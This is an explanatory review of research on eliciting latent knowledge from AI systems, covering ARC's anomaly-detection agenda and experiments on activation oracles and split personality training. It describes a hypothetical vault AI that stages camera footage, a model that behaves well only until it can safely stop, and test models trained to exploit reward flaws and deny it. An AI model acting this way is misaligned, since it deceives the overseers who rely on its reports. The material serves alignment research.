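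It also suggested testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. Backdoors are easier to study than real tampering because researchers know which inputs contain the trigger. In a related experiment, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs unlike those in training. The detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well on only some tasks. They measure how unusual the features are, without the explanations that ARC's proposal calls for.

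### Matolcsi's criticisms

Matolcsi (2025) worked as a researcher at ARC for about fifteen months before writing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts that doubts the plan can work. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, published on ARC's own website, Hilton (2025) recommended the series to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the vault defends it with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in place, but through a process unlike anything in training. ARC's other researchers agreed that such an outlandish case might set off the alarm. Matolcsi suspected that even a somewhat different drill would set it off, but added that the disagreement was hard to state precisely because nobody had a working algorithm.

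ARC had by then developed another way to tell tampering from a new defence. If the vault carries out only half of a plan to deceive the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Carrying out half of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. Developers could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predictor ever forecasts conflicting footage.

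Matolcsi called this clever but raised several objections. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although an efficient search might deal with that. A plan could also involve hiring people to do the tampering. Deleting only the hiring step leaves a consistent picture, so developers would have to delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works, and nobody knows how to do that. Deleting some parts, such as "gravity is constant", might make even an honest plan look incoherent.

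An honest vault could fail the test too. Suppose a robber attacks every camera and the vault defends them all. If half of the vault's actions are deleted, it protects only half the cameras, and the footage contradicts itself just as it would if the vault had done the tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution. The objection seems serious, because the vault is meant to stop robbers who attack cameras.

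ARC often studied an easier problem, in which developers have a slow AI they trust and want to detect when a faster one would give a different answer, without running the slow one. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this problem as well. A fast chess program and a search of every line of play often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching the program's activations to parts of the search.

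Another criticism is that an explanation could take too much for granted. It has to take some facts for granted, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because a network could contain no deeper explanation of them. Matolcsi asked what would stop it from also taking for granted that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. A model that behaves well only until it can safely stop doing so would then look normal.

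A researcher who had returned to ARC replied under the post in 2026. ARC now intends to explain everything a network computes and to take for granted only facts about its data, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method shouldn't take it for granted. The researcher admitted that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The new approach doesn't remove the false alarms about new defences, which another ARC researcher had listed among the objections that worried them most.

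### ARC's position since 2025

ARC has since worked on how to find explanations in the first place. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. This might reveal rare, catastrophic behaviour that never appears in a sample.

Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer, speaking only for himself, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He reports that many colleagues remain optimistic, but that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *returning to arc*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define a loss in terms of the causes of what they observe. He has spent little time on this recently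 because he thinks the main obstacle is finding explanations, and he gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable for neural networks.

ARC's most recent result concerns that obstacle. Its researchers believe that for any computation with random inputs, some estimate based on how the computation works is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same effort. They had hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, that the squared errors of some such estimate always shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Random sampling does not meet this standard, because its average squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Proving the conjecture would have given AI systems a precise target to search for, in place of the informal word "mechanistic".

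*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified with the proof checker Lean. ARC had already found estimates that meet the stronger standard for several problems, such as the share of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample does not refute the weaker principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for the overall agenda. They think it was a mistake to spend about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems would probably soon be able to solve, and have moved more of their effort to conceptual work.

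## What the penalties cost in computation and capability

Demski's test requires a search for every edit. The repairs also require extra reporters, compressors and repeated trials with noise, all of which use computation that a less careful developer would save. Christiano and colleagues reject methods that add too much overhead, because developers may not use a safe method if it gives them a much weaker system.

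### The competitiveness requirement

"Eliciting latent knowledge" compares each method with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would have trained without trying to make it answer honestly. To be competitive, a method must take a similar amount of computation to train, and the finished system must run in similar time and forecast about as accurately when nobody asks it anything. The paper gives no number for "similar", but its ideal is for the extra computation to grow more slowly than the benchmark's. For example, if the predictor's training computation grows 100-fold and its reporter's only 10-fold, a reporter that started at 10% of the predictor's computation falls to 1%.

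Christiano and colleagues set this requirement because they want to remove the economic reason for taking risks with incomprehensible models, even if those models turn out to be quick to build and extremely useful.

Developers train the reporter once, but they run it every time the vault considers a plan. Suppose that one answer takes a tenth of the computation of one forecast, and that each plan needs five answers. Checking every plan then increases the search's computation by 50%. Developers could check only the plans with the best-looking footage, but staged footage often looks best, so they might have to reject many plans before they found one with genuine footage. The change-size penalty adds no computation to the search, because developers compute it only during training.

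A penalty can also make the predictor less accurate, and recovering from even a small drop in accuracy can take much more computation. Suppose a penalty raises the forecasting loss from 2.00 to 2.05, and the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training. Getting back to 2.00 then takes 1.025²⁰ ≈ 1.64 times as much computation.

### Rewarding concepts that people recognise

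In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed adding a term to the predictor's loss that rewards it for using human concepts. In a deliberately cartoonish version, the predictor scores higher if people doing "digital neuroscience" on it have an easier time and find more interesting things. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons match nothing people recognise. Without an ontology mismatch, AI assistants could explain to people whatever the predictor had worked out.

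The Alignment Research Center thought that its existing counterexamples covered this idea. A reply, apparently by Cotra, cited the counterexample in which gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does. A developer who forces the predictor to use human concepts may therefore be outcompeted by one who doesn't.

Christiano agreed and added that much depends on the exact term. A reward for interesting findings would produce neurons designed to look interesting. The neurons should play some part in the predictor's computation, but he had no definition that would ensure this. The proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough, though they would then be solving most of the problem. To show that the proposal was competitive, someone would have to argue that every alien model has an understandable counterpart with similar complexity and the same behaviour.

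Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised the related possibility of letting some of a network's layers communicate with the next layer only in natural language. People would check that the sentences were relevant and concise, and developers might also require that changes to the inputs have sensible effects. Edits to the sentences would be easy to read, but the restriction could severely limit how much information passes between layers. A layer of 4,000 activations stored as 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, while fifty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 780.

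Karnofsky then asked why the same objection didn't defeat penalties on reporters, which are also meant to steer training away from something fast and simple (the human simulator) towards something slower and more complex. Xu replied that developers using a reporter train the predictor exactly as they would have trained the benchmark, then add a reporter that takes perhaps 10% as much compute. Doubling the reporter's compute would raise the total only from 110% to 120% of the benchmark's. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts, however, might make it lose the concepts that make its reasoning efficient.

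This answers Karnofsky only if an honest reporter takes little compute to train. Xu offered the 10% as a hope, and the example assumes that a human simulator takes that much compute to train. But in the usual counterexample to a complexity penalty, the predictor is so large that honest translation becomes far more complex than simulation. If training the honest reporter takes as much compute as training the predictor, the total is 200% of the predictor's training compute. Leaving the predictor alone protects the quality of its forecasts, but it doesn't limit the compute needed to train the reporter.

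### Searching for edits

The change-size penalty increases the computation the reporter needs because each edit requires a search. Ordinary training runs the reporter once per example and adjusts it. A search with 50 steps runs it about 50 more times, and each further question or alternative answer requires another search.

The table uses invented figures. In this example, running the predictor takes ten times as much computation as running the reporter, both train on the same number of examples, and each search has 50 steps. Developers store the predictor's states, so editing a state requires running only the reporter, while editing an input requires running both.

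| Method | Reporter's training cost, as a share of the predictor's |
|---|---|
| No search | 10% |
| Edit the state in every example | 510% |
| Edit the state in one example in 100 | 15% |
| Edit the input in one example in 100 | 65% |

Hudson expected input edits to need larger changes. They also take a lot of computation in these figures because every step of the search includes a full run of the predictor. Checking a state edit only after recomputing the later variables takes more computation for the same reason.

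Running the search on only a few examples may be enough. Christiano said of a different use of computation in training that developers can use a great deal of it on each example because they don't need many good examples to rule out bad reporters. Using few examples seems reasonable for a test that a dishonest reporter clearly fails, but less obviously so for a penalty that has to outweigh small advantages of the simulator throughout training. The number of steps may also have to grow with the size of the state.

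People also have to spend time judging the answers that follow each edit. At two minutes per edit, 10,000 edits take about 333 hours. A model trained to predict these judgements would reduce that time, but it would add its own mistakes.

Developers can save computation by stopping each search early, but the penalty then favours reporters whose edits are easy to find, because it falls on whatever edit the search has found. A note in one activation may take a few steps to find, whereas a consistent change to hundreds of scattered variables may take thousands. By contrast, the penalty on working with many predictors uses a search for a simpler predictor that suits the reporter, and Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter could lower its loss by making this search intractable. They think a real version would have to measure how much the reporter helps to compress each step of the predictor's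 training, instead of trying to compress the finished predictor.

If a reporter needs little compute, developers can use many of them, which is why Christiano favoured large ensembles. But ten reporters that each use 10% of the predictor's compute together use as much as the predictor, and at 15% each they use 50% more. The proposal to have one reporter make the edit and another answer the questions also needs several reporters, plus a further run for every pair.

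All these figures assume that the predictor is frozen. If the penalty also trains the predictor, it can favour states that are easy to edit over states that forecast well. Suppose that recording the diamond in twenty variables gives a forecasting loss of 2.00 and an average edit of 11 changes, while recording it in one variable gives a loss of 2.05 and an edit of 1. With a weight of λ on edit size, training chooses the worse predictor when

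λ × (11 − 1) > 2.05 − 2.00

or λ > 0.005. Under the scaling assumption above, that choice costs as much as 64% more training. Freezing the predictor avoids this loss, but the reporter then has to work with whatever state the predictor happens to have.

### Solutions without a limit on cost

Kaplan asked for an example of a strategy that the Alignment Research Center believed would solve the problem and that failed only because it sacrificed too much capability. Improving an inefficient solution is often easier than finding one, so if no such example existed, looking for one might be a useful research project.

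Christiano's answer was to train the model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. People could still improve their predictions with science, debate and other help from AI. Such a model gains little from using knowledge that its evaluators lack. If nobody understands how a pattern of memory access corrupts the camera, people's forecasts won't include the effect. The vault's AI then can't choose a plan because of that effect, but it also can't use its knowledge of the effect to stop a thief.

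Kaplan replied that the question was about a strategy that could reach any level of superhuman ability. Such a strategy might need very large resources, and might need more as ability grew, but it would never limit the ability that could be reached. Predicting human predictions does limit it. Christiano knew of no strategy that would solve the problem, even with very large resources. He thought finding one would be major progress, and guessed that it would be most of the way to a full solution.

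Another participant asked whether the problem would already be solved with unlimited computation, since the counterexample to having AI help people learn more depends on the requirement to be competitive. The respondent guessed that this strategy would still fail, though less obviously. Developers would still have only a finite set of training examples, and people who could delegate to unlimited copies of themselves might never work out all of science. A goal-directed process might also arise inside such a large computation and take it over. The respondent called these counterexamples "a bit of a mess" and hoped for clearer ones.

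This weakens the idea that the problem is hard because solutions must be competitive. That requirement rules out some proposals that might work with more computation or reduced capability, but nobody in the discussion had a method that kept superhuman ability and was known to work, however much computation it used.

### Demski's three levels

Demski asked how much computation honest translation could require. If there is no upper limit, no practical method can produce it, so a solution has to include an argument that translation can't be that hard. Proving that an algorithm is practical may be enough to show this. A search for a reporter usually runs the candidates, so a proof that the search finishes in reasonable time is usually also a proof that the reporter it finds is fast enough, at least on the training examples. A commenter suggested a lower standard, under which a correct procedure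 counts as a solution even if it is too slow to use, as exact inference is in large Bayes nets.

Christiano replied that honest translation can be arbitrarily complex, but probably not relative to the predictor. If so, training the reporter and predictor together might not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

Demski described three versions of the problem, numbered from 3 (the hardest) to 1. They differ in what counts as knowledge.

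At **level 3**, the predictor's state means everything that one can infer from it. If the state encodes how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter must be able to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never computed that. A reporter that met this standard would leave out none of the predictor's knowledge, but might have to simulate the world in great detail.

**Level 2.** A system knows something only if a slightly different version of it could report the information. Suppose a programmer owns a book that explains an excellent sorting algorithm. The programmer can look it up and use it, so in a practical sense they know how to write it. They don't know it if the book is encrypted. Demski's provisional definition uses a program that receives the full record of the predictor's computation and gives two yes-or-no outputs. One is whether the program can tell if a fact holds, and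 the other is whether the fact holds. With K for the program's length and T for its running time, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the fact in a given situation if the program can tell there and

K + log T < L

The program may decline to answer, but it must never answer wrongly. Demski saw that this rule is too strict, because it excludes a translation that is right 95% of the time. It may also be too lenient, because a program could recognise a single situation and give a memorised answer. The leniency didn't worry Demski, because a reporter that tells people more than the predictor knows does no harm.

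The logarithm does affect how much computation is allowed, however, because it gives running time very little weight. The score is the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A program of 5,000 bits that decrypts a message by trying 2¹²⁸ keys scores about 5,128, while an honest translator of a million bits that finishes in 2³⁰ steps scores 1,000,030. Any limit high enough to include the translator therefore also includes a decryption that no computer could finish, which the encrypted book example was meant to exclude.

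Demski hoped that level 2 would at least cover the facts a vault relies on in its plans. If the vault's actions depend on a fact, some program close to the vault should be able to report it. This is a conjecture, and even if it is true, finding the program might still be intractable.

At level 1, the predictor must also know what it knows. Demski imagines a person who believes that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of that person could answer chemistry questions correctly, but the person doesn't know this. Demski argues that deceiving somebody requires knowing that one could have told the truth. A solution at level 1 might therefore eliminate deception, and it might limit the computation needed to find a translator as well as to run one. It would give weaker guarantees, and Demski had no formal definition for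 it.

Christiano placed his own standard below level 2, because it covers only information that changes the model's behaviour and so lowers its loss. It is neither stricter nor looser than level 1, since a model's behaviour can depend on a fact without the model knowing that it does. Under this standard, he saw some hope that an honest reporter would not have to be more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model of the world.

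### Whether an honest reporter can keep growing

Hudson's *Bounded complexity of solving ELK and its implications* (July 2022) argues that the complexity has a limit. One way to reach a limit on length needs two premises. A single procedure of fixed length must be able to find the honest reporter for any predictor it receives, and the reporter must be allowed to run that procedure on its own predictor. Then

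length of the shortest honest reporter ≤ length of the procedure + a small constant

however large the predictor is. If this is right, the complexity penalty's counterexample can't rely on a translator that grows for ever.

Assuming that such a procedure exists is close to assuming that the problem has a solution. The limit also has to be low enough to help. To recognise a diamond in an unfamiliar net, the procedure probably has to include much of what people know about diamonds. It may therefore be longer than a human simulator, and a complexity penalty would then still favour the simulator.

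A short program can run for a very long time. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting such a reporter do much of its work before it sees the situation it has to answer questions about, so that it doesn't repeat a long computation for each situation. That would keep answers fast, but developers would still have to spend computation on the search.

### Sharing the cost

The person who replied to Karnofsky, apparently Cotra, conceded that forcing human concepts on a predictor might work in practice, but only if the loss of ability were fairly small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous alternative. They gave the visible thoughts project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, as an example of work in this direction. But the Alignment Research Center was not looking for a solution of that form.

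In a later discussion of the politics of AI safety, Karnofsky described some ways things could go well. The safe method might require little extra computation and sacrifice little capability. A project with a lead of a few months might use that time for further safety work, or a system of standards and monitoring might block less cautious training and deployment.

To compare extra computation with such a lead, suppose that the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every five months. A method that needs 20% more computation then sets a developer back by about six weeks, and one that needs ten times as much sets it back by nearly 17 months. A lead of a few months covers the first delay but not the second. If a method instead limits the ability a system can reach, extra time doesn't get a developer past that limit, so an agreement to stay under it has to last as long as the limit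 does.

Christiano and colleagues would rather not depend on agreement, and think a worst-case solution would help most if AI advances quickly and the response is uncoordinated. They report that some of the optimists they have spoken to expect honest answers to be easy to get. Others expect that developers can limit themselves to training weaker systems and use those to find a better method. This second group accepts a limit on capability but expects it to be temporary.

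## Experiments on reading and editing the internal states of language models

Experiments can help determine whether honest answers are easy to get, and most use language models. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token of a text, usually a word or part of one. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for that token. In these experiments, the language model stands in for the predictor, and whatever reads its activations stands in for the reporter.

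Demski's test assumes that the reporter states the facts that the predictor represents, even when the predictor's output suggests otherwise. It also assumes that any edit that changes the reporter's answer will change what the predictor goes on to compute. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more than the second.

If someone who saw only the text could have answered just as well, a reporter's high score is no evidence that it read anything more from the model's internal state, because a human simulator could have earned the same score.

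### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it will read, called the target. Training leaves the copy's own parameters alone and adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. To ask a question, the researchers run the target on some text, take activations from a middle layer, and insert them into the oracle's prompt in place of dummy tokens. If v is one list of the target's activations and h is the oracle's own list at the dummy token, the oracle continues from

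h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The inserted part therefore always has the same length as h, whichever layer or model it came from.

The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 came from LatentQA, a method and dataset that Pan and colleagues published in 2024. In these, the target is given instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about them. For a target with 8 billion parameters, training took ten hours on one graphics processor, so this kind of reporter easily stays within the limit Xu hoped for, which was adding no more than about 10% to the predictor's compute.

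A person with the full text could have answered every question in that training set. The tests instead covered facts that the target had learnt in separate training and that the text didn't reveal. In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but had learnt never to say it. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction without disclosing it. In a third, three open models had learnt invented biographies of 100 people, and the oracle had to identify details such as a person's favourite food from the activations for "My name is" followed by the person's name.

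| Hidden fact | Oracle | Comparison | Could a reader of the text tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% (best earlier method that reads activations) | No |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier method that reads activations) | Perhaps, by decoding it |
| Invented biography | About 14% | About 5% (oracle without training) | No |

The researchers knew the right answer in every case. The secret word is the strongest evidence, because the oracle had no training on secrets and the conversation it read contained no hints, so a human simulator would have had no basis for naming the word. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence, because it was in base64, a standard format that ordinary software can decode.

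The oracles still missed most of the words and biographies. The targets themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about the biographies correctly, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that this knowledge was brittle, because they did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target, the oracle reached 35%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that doesn't use activations did better than the oracle. It has the target continue a message written in the user's voice that begins "The secret is".

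A further test used six models, each trained to give bad advice in one field, such as finance or medicine. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations and those of the same model before that training. An auditing program that used the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5, meaning it usually identified the field. A specialised method also scored 2, and a program that could only talk to the models did slightly worse, so reading activations added little here.

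None of these secrets would mislead an evaluator as staged footage does. Someone reading the conversation would not know the secret word, whereas the vault's video would convince a viewer that the diamond was safe. The experiments therefore did not test whether the oracle's answers would be correct when the text was convincing but false.

### Whether readers recover more than the text

A reader can also score well by working out what text the target saw and answering from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency from activations for a text about the country. With Llama 3.1 8B, a reader trained on LatentQA was right 64% of the time, and so was the same language model when it received the text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the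 reader was right 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the model given only the text.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. On most tasks, these answers scored close to the reader's. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a human simulator to do well on these questions.

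This work introduced the biography test, in three versions. In the first, people's attributes matched the stereotypes associated with their names. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes, and in the third they invented both the names and the attributes. The results below are for country of origin, with a Llama model as the target.

| Version | Text only | Reader given activations |
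|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could have guessed the answer from the name. When the target had learnt the shuffled biographies, the reader's answers matched the original, stereotyped biographies better than the shuffled ones. It was reporting its own expectations, much as a human simulator reports what a person would expect.

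Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a reader that had learnt the invented biographies and a target that had not. A reader that relied only on the target's internal states should have scored 0, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of that may be guesswork, because the biographies it was trained on had at most ten possible values per attribute. Activation oracles' later score of 14% on shuffled biographies suggests that broader training makes a reader rely slightly less on what it has already learnt.

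*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) tested the released oracles on facts that nobody had trained into the target model. In one experiment, Qwen 3 32B worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary figure. At 54 points, the researchers made the model write the same neutral words in both versions. The oracle read the activations for those words and was asked whether any information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 pairs, as a human simulator that saw only those words would have done, and it never named the missing figure. The researchers knew which problems were incomplete, but they did not show that the activations for those words recorded the difference, so the oracle may have had no relevant information to find.

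In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It predicted "the number 10" whether the answer was −8,369 or 2,408. A third test concerned sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The score was the AUC, the probability of rating a randomly chosen sycophantic answer above a randomly chosen independent one, so guessing would score 0.5. The oracle scored 0.55 to 0.60. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

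Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute much of this poor performance to how the oracles were scored. Oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. Because of this bias, the original oracle of Karvonen and colleagues had an accuracy of only 0.50 on one sycophancy task, but the strength of its "no" still varied with the truth, and its AUC was 0.83. The earlier result was already an AUC, so the bias doesn't explain it, and the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks.

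Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle needs activations from enough tokens. When asked why Qwen 3 8B was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activations and 2.10 from those of the last 50 tokens. Qwen 3 8B itself scored below 2.10 when it could read the whole text. This counts in the oracle's favour, though a stronger language model might have got more out of the same text.

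The main change was to the training questions. Another model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the target's activations on the first part. With this and other changes, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 on a set of tests where guessing scores 0. The method gets its correct answers from what the target goes on to write, so it would not supply answers about a theft that never shows in the predicted footage.

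Oracles also invent details. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's plain-text answer gives no sign of how certain it is. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep the answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues got 46.6% of single answers right. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. This check exposes random errors, but a reader that always simulates a person would answer consistently and pass it.

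### When the reader starts from the model under suspicion

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original version of a model and then applied it to versions with planted secrets, but developers may not have a clean original. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles directly on models that already had an odd habit. One set of models, based on OLMo 2 1B, favoured Italian food, and another kept bringing up submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in related models, yet it detected the submarines about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model did. Similarly, in the secret-word models, each oracle did worst on the word hidden by the model it was trained on.

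They speculate that the oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present. Suppose one activation has the value 5 in every state of the Italian-food model. No training answer depends on that value, so the oracle learns to disregard it. If the oracle is instead trained on a clean model, where the same activation stays near 0, a value of 5 stands out later.

The vault's owner faces the situation that Fornasiere and colleagues studied, because the reporter has to learn from the only predictor available. But tampering happens only in some episodes, unlike a constant habit. If their explanation is right, the blind spot covers tendencies that affect every internal state, and their result is weaker evidence that a reporter would miss a single hidden theft. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes more generally between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put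 into words.

### Split Personality Training

A model can also act as its own reporter. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add an adapter that stays off while a model answers the user, so it can't affect the answer. When the answer is complete, they switch the adapter on and insert an instruction to review the answer. The model then writes a review that ends with "pass" or "fail".

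They recognised that reviews written by someone who had seen only the answer could train a human simulator. They therefore had the target model respond to each task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews after seeing both responses, knowing which instructions had produced each. This gives the labeller an advantage like that of the trusted operator who deliberately fools the vault's camera.

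The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been deliberately trained to believe that the system scoring its answers has certain flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that include country populations in brackets. The model exploits these imaginary flaws and has learnt to deny doing so. Half of the test responses contained such an exploit, and the researchers knew which ones.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
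|---|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving model, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the responses | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The misbehaving model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The outsider in this comparison had no training as a reviewer, so the gap between 72% and 96% does not show that the misbehaving model has knowledge an outsider lacks. In *ablating split personality training*, a member of the project team gave the same training to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never exploited anything, and it matched the misbehaving model's score. A reviewer that relies only on the responses can therefore reach that score, and so could a well-trained human simulator.

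The wording of the two models' reviews does differ. The misbehaving model often cited the imaginary Oxford study on which its false beliefs were based. Across 1,000 reviews, it used the word "reward" in 10.8%, against 0.5% for the clean model, which described the same exploits as padding or flattery. The adapter seems to reveal some of what the model had learnt to hide, even though a model can pass the benchmark without it.

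Better evidence comes from a test with no response to review. Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked the misbehaving model about itself. It often listed the habits it had learnt, such as asking for tips in German and giving excessive compliments in Chinese. An outsider could not have inferred these habits from an empty conversation. A longer report by Dietz, also called *Split Personality Training*, gives an example where the model denied having such habits but listed them in the denial. However, these are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

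Dietz and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the method's accuracy comes from latent knowledge:

1. They trained Gemma 3 12B to review its own responses, then paired the responses with the wrong instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points.
2. They repeated this with Gemma trained on responses from another model, Qwen 3 14B. Gemma had no intentions of its own to recall in this case, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points.
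3. They attributed the difference, 4.7 points, to latent knowledge.

The subtraction assumes that superficial clues are equally useful in both sets of responses, and Dietz and colleagues call the result approximate. The result describes the fall in accuracy after a swap, so it doesn't mean that half of all correct reviews depend on hidden knowledge.

The method failed on made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent a made-up statistic as false. If so, the model would have no latent knowledge of the falsehood by the tests that Christiano and colleagues use, and missing it would not be a fault in the reporter.

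### The benchmarks of 2023

Simpler methods of reading internal states have been studied for longer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) took eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and trained each one separately on 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given the name Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

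The reader was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Mallen and colleagues trained it on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested it on hard ones with Bob in the prompt. They measured success by

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers with Alice. The averages were 0.53 and 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. Without the step from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. A detector that looked for unusual activations, without any examples of Bob, separated the two characters with an AUC of 0.95, though the 2025 follow-up on quirky models found that such detectors work well on only some tasks.

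Because the wrong answers were planted and the truth was known, the benchmark could reveal whether a probe had learnt the wrong thing. The probe could have learnt to predict the model's output, since with Alice this is the same as the truth. It mostly did not, which is encouraging evidence that reporters trained on easy cases may generalise well.

Whether a human simulator would have scored as well depends on the question. Anyone who can add could answer Bob's sums correctly from the text, and nobody designed his mistakes to fool a person. But a probe that only adds up weighted activations can't do much arithmetic itself, so it has to rely on the network's own computation. An activation oracle is a whole language model, so it could reconstruct the text and do the sum itself. The more a reader can compute, the less its correct answers reveal about the network it reads. A sufficiently flexible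 reader can fit the labels using activations from nearly any network, as long as they preserve the input. A weighted sum, however, may be too simple to extract a fact that the predictor stores in a more complex form.

Mallen and colleagues also planted the errors using small adapters, which may have left the models' original knowledge in place and changed only the final answer. A predictor that had always worked with concepts foreign to humans might not contain comparable knowledge.

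Another benchmark from 2023 more closely resembles the vault example. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, Roger and colleagues trained models to predict measurements that stand in for an outcome, much as camera footage stands in for the diamond. They then trained readers only on cases where the measurements were accurate, and checked the readers' predictions in other cases against the known outcomes. A human simulator should do well on the training cases and badly on the others. Mallen and colleagues note that Roger and colleagues did not train their models to know the true answers. A reader may therefore fail because the model never knew the outcome.

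### What happens after an edit

Even if a reader interprets activations accurately, edits made with it may still be inaccurate. Demski's proposal requires searching for activations that make the reader give a chosen answer, and Pan and colleagues used LatentQA to steer models in a similar way. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) planned to use LatentQA's reader for comparison but could not get results from the released code and model.

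Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, edit activations through text. They jointly train one model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it needs no labels. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

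They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The edit then went as follows:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description.
2. They rebuilt activations from the original description and from the altered one, and took the difference Δ.
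3. They added Δ to the model's real activations h at that one point, scaled to a chosen strength α:

h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

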